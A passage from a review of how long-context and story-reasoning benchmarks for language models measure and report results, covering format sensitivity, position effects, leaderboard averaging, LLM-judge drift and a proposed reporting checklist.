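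Petty and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 256 updates, then tested them on longer ones. Transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic tiers at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell on longer problems. Models built on Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that overwrites a fixed-size memory as it reads, remained perfectly accurate on the three easier tiers up to 64,000 updates. Testing beyond the training lengths helps distinguish a general method from one that works only on familiar lengths, but it doesn't show which faulty method a model used.

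### The same problem in six formats

StateBench presents each problem in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet edits and people moving between rooms. Another format follows RULER, an older benchmark that hides facts in unrelated text. The smaller models that Petty and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on r-trivial problems in the RULER format and close to chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet edits.

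Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes research notes, repeated the comparison with three public models on 76 r-trivial problems. Each problem had five possible answers, so chance was 20%:

| Model | RULER format | Computer code | Spreadsheet edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 85% | 76% | 25% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 97% | 93% | 42% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 100% | 88% |

SmolLM2-360M, the smallest model, solved 47 problems in the RULER format that it failed as spreadsheet edits, and only one problem showed the reverse. Length can't explain the gap, because the RULER versions were the longest of the three. Choosing between old and new values can't explain it either, because every update in this tier repeats the same value. The gap also remained on the 24 problems without irrelevant notes that might have misled the model, where it failed 15 as spreadsheet edits and only one in the RULER format.

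These models are very small, and the gap narrowed as they became more capable. Still, a tester who used only the spreadsheet format might have mistaken a failure to read "Enter 98 in cell B1" for poor tracking. For the pretrained models, Petty and colleagues report each model's best score over the six formats, which Foma points out is the optimistic end of a wide range.

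## What should evaluations of long-story reasoning measure and report?

A model's best score over six formats doesn't show how much its performance varies, and neither does an average. With long texts, an average can also leave out where the needed material appeared. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, found that none of 11 well-known long-context benchmarks controlled task position, surrounding text and length together for reasoning tasks.

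Retrieval tests commonly control where the evidence appears. Needle in a Haystack hides one fact at different depths of a long text, and RULER does something similar with several kinds of task. Two reasoning benchmarks, BABILong and LongReason, vary position only in a side analysis or between two extremes. Six others, including LongBench and SCROLLS, use natural documents and leave the evidence where it occurs in the source. InfiniteBench mixes both approaches.

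### Moving a question to the middle

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much position could matter. They put a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long text. The rest of the text consisted of other maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. Each combination used 50 problems. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of a text of about 64,000 tokens:

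| Model | Among worked solutions | Among unanswered problems | Among unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | not reported |
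| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | not reported |

Some of these drops are large. When problems were placed among worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of those at the end and 8% of those in the middle. When they were placed among unrelated prose, it solved all 50 in the middle, and only Qwen clearly did worse there. For most of the models tested this way, position mattered mainly when the text contained other problems.

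This suggests a simpler explanation for much of the drop. The question moved with the rest of the problem, so a model could answer a different question. In the first five models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because the answers are often small whole numbers. Zhang and colleagues accept that, among unanswered problems, the effect may be interference from similar questions.

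In texts of 8,000 tokens with worked solutions, all of Qwen's wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to the last problem in the text. At 32,000 tokens, 77% did. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, 5% or less matched at both lengths. Qwen apparently copied the last answer in the text instead of solving the last problem, which looks like recency bias.

Adding a copy of the problem at the end of the 8,000-token texts brought all nine models within 4 points of their usual score when the problem is at the end. The models could evidently solve the problems, but the copy also made it clearer which question to answer. Story tests normally put the question last, so these drops in score don't predict how much a model's score would fall when only the key events move.

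The exact sizes are also uncertain. On a second sample of problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 90% in the middle among unanswered problems, compared with 76% on the first.

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked the results that developers had published for the four newest models, looking for seven families of long-context benchmarks. None of the 28 possible entries appeared in the main results tables, though four appeared in tables for a base model or a small experimental version. By comparison, coding and agent benchmarks filled 20 of 28 possible entries.

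The check covered only four developers, all Chinese, and not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some of the seven benchmark families, such as LongBench, don't control position, so publishing scores on them would not have shown whether position affects the models.

### What one average leaves out

A model's average score can depend heavily on where the test places its problems. MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% on problems at the end and 8% on problems in the middle, so it would average 52% if the problems were split evenly between the two positions and 87% if nine in ten were at the end.

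Real test sets can be just as uneven. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that answers in SQuAD v2, a popular set of questions about short passages, tend to appear near the start of the passage. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, measured what such a skew can do to scores. They trained eight search models on questions whose answers stood early in a document, and trained the same eight on questions whose answers were spread evenly. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and reward a model for ranking the right documents near the top:

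| Test set | Where the evidence stands | Trained on early answers | Trained on evenly spread answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | mostly near the start | 0.491 | 0.357 |
| HotpotQA | mostly near the start | 0.338 | 0.284 |
| SciFact | more spread out | 0.351 | 0.393 |

The models that favoured early text did best on the two skewed sets, but they were less robust when the position of the evidence changed. These search models rank documents rather than answer questions about stories, but a story benchmark with the same skew could also give higher scores to models that favour early text.

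*DocScope* (2026) offers some evidence that position matters less than this suggests. In its long documents, accuracy fell as the pages with the evidence lay further apart, but had no clear upward or downward trend with their average position. Accuracy could still depend on position, because a U-shaped curve has no such trend either. The average also hides where the evidence is, since pages 1 and 99 have the same average position as pages 49 and 51.

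Averaging over congruent and incongruent items can also hide a shortcut. Multiple-choice items can make the shortcut even harder to notice, because a model can't make an old-value error if the outdated value is not among the options.

Cut-off replies, like DeepSeek-R1's in StorySim, lower the average too. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by raising the reply limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens for three models. Accuracy changed by −6 to +5 points, so cut-off replies don't explain their largest drops.

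### Reporting a whole curve

Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) give an example of fuller reporting in *Mixing Matters*. They used 800 of the Wikipedia questions from *Lost in the Middle* and wrote ten prompts for each. The prompts for a question contained the same ten documents and differed only in the position of the document with the answer. They also asked each question without that document and with that document alone.

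Pythia-2.8B, a small transformer, answered 9.1% of the questions correctly without the right document and 64.0% when that document was the only one in the prompt. These scores give a scale for judging the position effect, since the model would probably stay near 64% even if it used the text perfectly. Its accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the right document at the start of the prompt than in the middle (95% interval 3.2 to 7.2), and 7.5 points higher with it at the end than in the middle (95% interval 5.4 to 9.7). Behera and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling questions, keeping each question's ten answers together.

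The layout of the prompt mattered as much as the position of the document. On 200 questions, a different template cut the advantage of placing the document at the start from 7.0 points to 0.5. A tester using only one template could have reported a clear preference for early text or almost none, depending on the template. Behera and colleagues call their results exploratory and have held back 1,855 questions to test them later.

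### HELM Long Context

Leaderboards usually report much less. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, a leaderboard from Stanford, compared eleven models on five tasks. Each task had 100 items, with inputs of up to about 128,000 words. GPT-4.1 came first with a mean score of 0.588, made up as follows:

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4.1's score |
|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | answer a question from one short passage among many | 0.88 |
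| RULER HotPotQA | combine facts from several short passages | 0.70 |
| ∞Bench En.MC | answer a multiple-choice question about a novel | 0.97 |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | summarise a novel | 0.174 |
| OpenAI-MRCR | repeat one of several similar texts, such as the sixth riddle about cars | 0.214 |

The mean combines different kinds of score. The 0.97 is the share of answers that were correct, while the 0.174 measures how much the wording of a summary overlaps with a reference summary, so it doesn't mean that 17% of the summaries were right.

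The two RULER tasks test whether a model can find and combine facts in a large collection of passages. Mai and Attia don't break the scores down by position, but they publish all prompts and replies, so other researchers could do so. But with 100 items spread over ten positions, each position's score would be based on only ten items and have a margin of error of about 30 points.

The multiple-choice task comes closest to long-story reasoning. It replaces the main characters' names to stop models from answering from memory, but the sample prompt still mentions InGen, the company in *Jurassic Park*, so a model could easily recognise the book. The sample question asks which dinosaur the characters presume attacked someone "by the end of the novel". The answer is the characters' latest belief, so a model might get it right just by favouring late text.

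The riddle task could show the most about positional shortcuts, because the text contains several riddles the model could choose from. If a model kept repeating the last riddle when asked for the sixth, that would be evidence of recency bias. The published score measures only how closely the reply resembles the right text, and a reply without the required opening code scores zero even if the riddle is perfect.

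The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals. The models in second to fifth place have mean scores between 0.530 and 0.519, and by a rough calculation each mean has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the published means don't establish their order. Comparing the models item by item could narrow that margin.

Mai and Attia also report that the ranking closely matches HELM's leaderboard for general capabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This raises a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring what Matters* that scores on a valid test should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and only with those. By that standard, the ranking may mostly reflect general ability. The correlation alone can't show this, because models that are better in general may also be better with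 long texts.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53% offered evidence of their validity, while only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend measuring the parts of an ability separately and checking whether errors come from something unrelated, such as the required format.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many separate measurements should improve the estimate of an ability even if each has problems. That works for faults that differ between benchmarks, but if most benchmarks place the evidence early, averaging their results keeps the skew. Kearns also found that the abilities researchers extract statistically from many benchmarks are often proxies for model size.

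### When a model grades the answers

A simple program can grade a short answer such as "garden". For longer replies, such as an explanation of why Ben thinks Ana is there, testers often use another language model as a judge, and what it has already read may affect its grading.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models on yes-or-no verdicts about code, online comments and meals. Each item came either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier items whose verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The earlier items shifted the verdicts by about 5 percentage points on average. The model's most common verdict changed in 15.3% of comparisons, although some of these changes would also occur between two sets of runs in new conversations. The standardised effect was more than twice as large on items where the model's verdicts already varied a lot in new conversations.

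Temkit concludes that judges drift towards the verdicts already in the conversation, but the direction is unclear from the study's numbers. The study's formula defines the score after a mostly-"no" history as the change in the share of "no" verdicts. That score averaged −11 points, which would mean "no" became less common. A separate measurement on code review is consistent with this reading, since the probability of "yes" rose after both kinds of history in GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. Earlier material evidently changes verdicts, but it may not make them more like the earlier ones.

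The position of the earlier verdicts made no detectable difference. In the same two models, five turns of mostly "no" verdicts shifted later verdicts by 36 points when placed at the start of a 50-turn conversation, 39 at the end and 38 when spread throughout. Their content mattered more. When Temkit replaced the earlier verdicts with factual questions and answers, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama.

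Missing answers make the overall effect less certain. About 7% of replies contained no verdict that Temkit's program could read. If all of those replies had gone against the effect, it would be about a seventh as large.

The study is most relevant to a judge that marks hundreds of story answers in one conversation. If the judge marked all the answers from early-position stories before those from late-position ones, a drift in its verdicts could be mistaken for a position effect in the model under test. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item or, if that would cost too much, marking the items in a mixed order.

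A judge that reads a single long transcript once has no earlier verdicts to follow, but it may still use some parts of the transcript poorly. A tester can check this by planting the same mistake early in one copy of the transcript, in the middle of another and late in a third, then counting how often the judge finds it in each position.

### Is it wrong to favour the latest mention?

In ordinary text, the latest mention of a fact is often the right one, and openings often set the scene for what follows. Salvatore and colleagues note that memory researchers regard recency as a sensible adaptation to settings where recent information is more likely to be needed again. Studies have found this pattern in news articles, emails and social media posts. A test in which the latest mention is wrong half the time could therefore penalise a habit that helps readers. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*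 (2022) similarly argues that, in general, too little balancing of training and test data leaves misleading correlations, while too much removes meaningful information.

The objection has some merit. Suppose the last location mentioned is the right answer in 90% of ordinary stories. The rule "give the last location" then scores 90%, while a model that tracks events but makes some mistakes might score 85%. Someone who cares only about accuracy on such stories should prefer the rule. On a balanced set, where the last location is right half the time, the rule would score 50% and the model that tracks events would still score 85%.

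Relying on what usually happens is reasonable when the text leaves the answer open, as when a story doesn't make clear whether Ben saw Ana leave the garden. In StorySim, the rules and events determine what Ben knows, so a model that answers "attic" has ignored evidence in the text. Exceptions such as a flashback, a lie or a missed event matter even when they are few, because the plot often depends on them.

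An evaluation can report results on natural and balanced sets separately instead of choosing between them. Accuracy on a natural set estimates how often a model will be right on stories of that kind, while a balanced set tests whether the model's answers depend on the events. Bean and colleagues call for both in their checklist, recommending representative items as well as items that target known weaknesses.

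Separate scores also let readers estimate accuracy for their own material. If the shortcut gives the right answer in a share p of the stories, then

expected accuracy = p × congruent accuracy + (1 − p) × incongruent accuracy.

A model that scores 90% on congruent stories and 60% on incongruent ones would score 87% overall on a set where the latest mention is right in nine stories out of ten, and 75% on a set where it is right in half of them. This calculation assumes that natural stories are as hard as the constructed ones, so it can't replace a test on natural stories.

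### What a report should contain

For questions about Ana and Ben, a report should give the following separately for natural and balanced stories:

- accuracy with the key events early, in the middle and late, along with the scores when the model receives only the key events and when it receives none of them;
- the scores of simple positional rules on the same items, such as "give Ana's last location" and "give the first place they shared";
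- the number of wrong answers that name Ana's last location, an outdated location, the place where she met Ben, or a room she never entered;
- the rates of cut-off replies, refusals and unreadable answers at each position, and the limit on reply length;
- the number of stories, with a 95% interval for each score and for each difference between positions.
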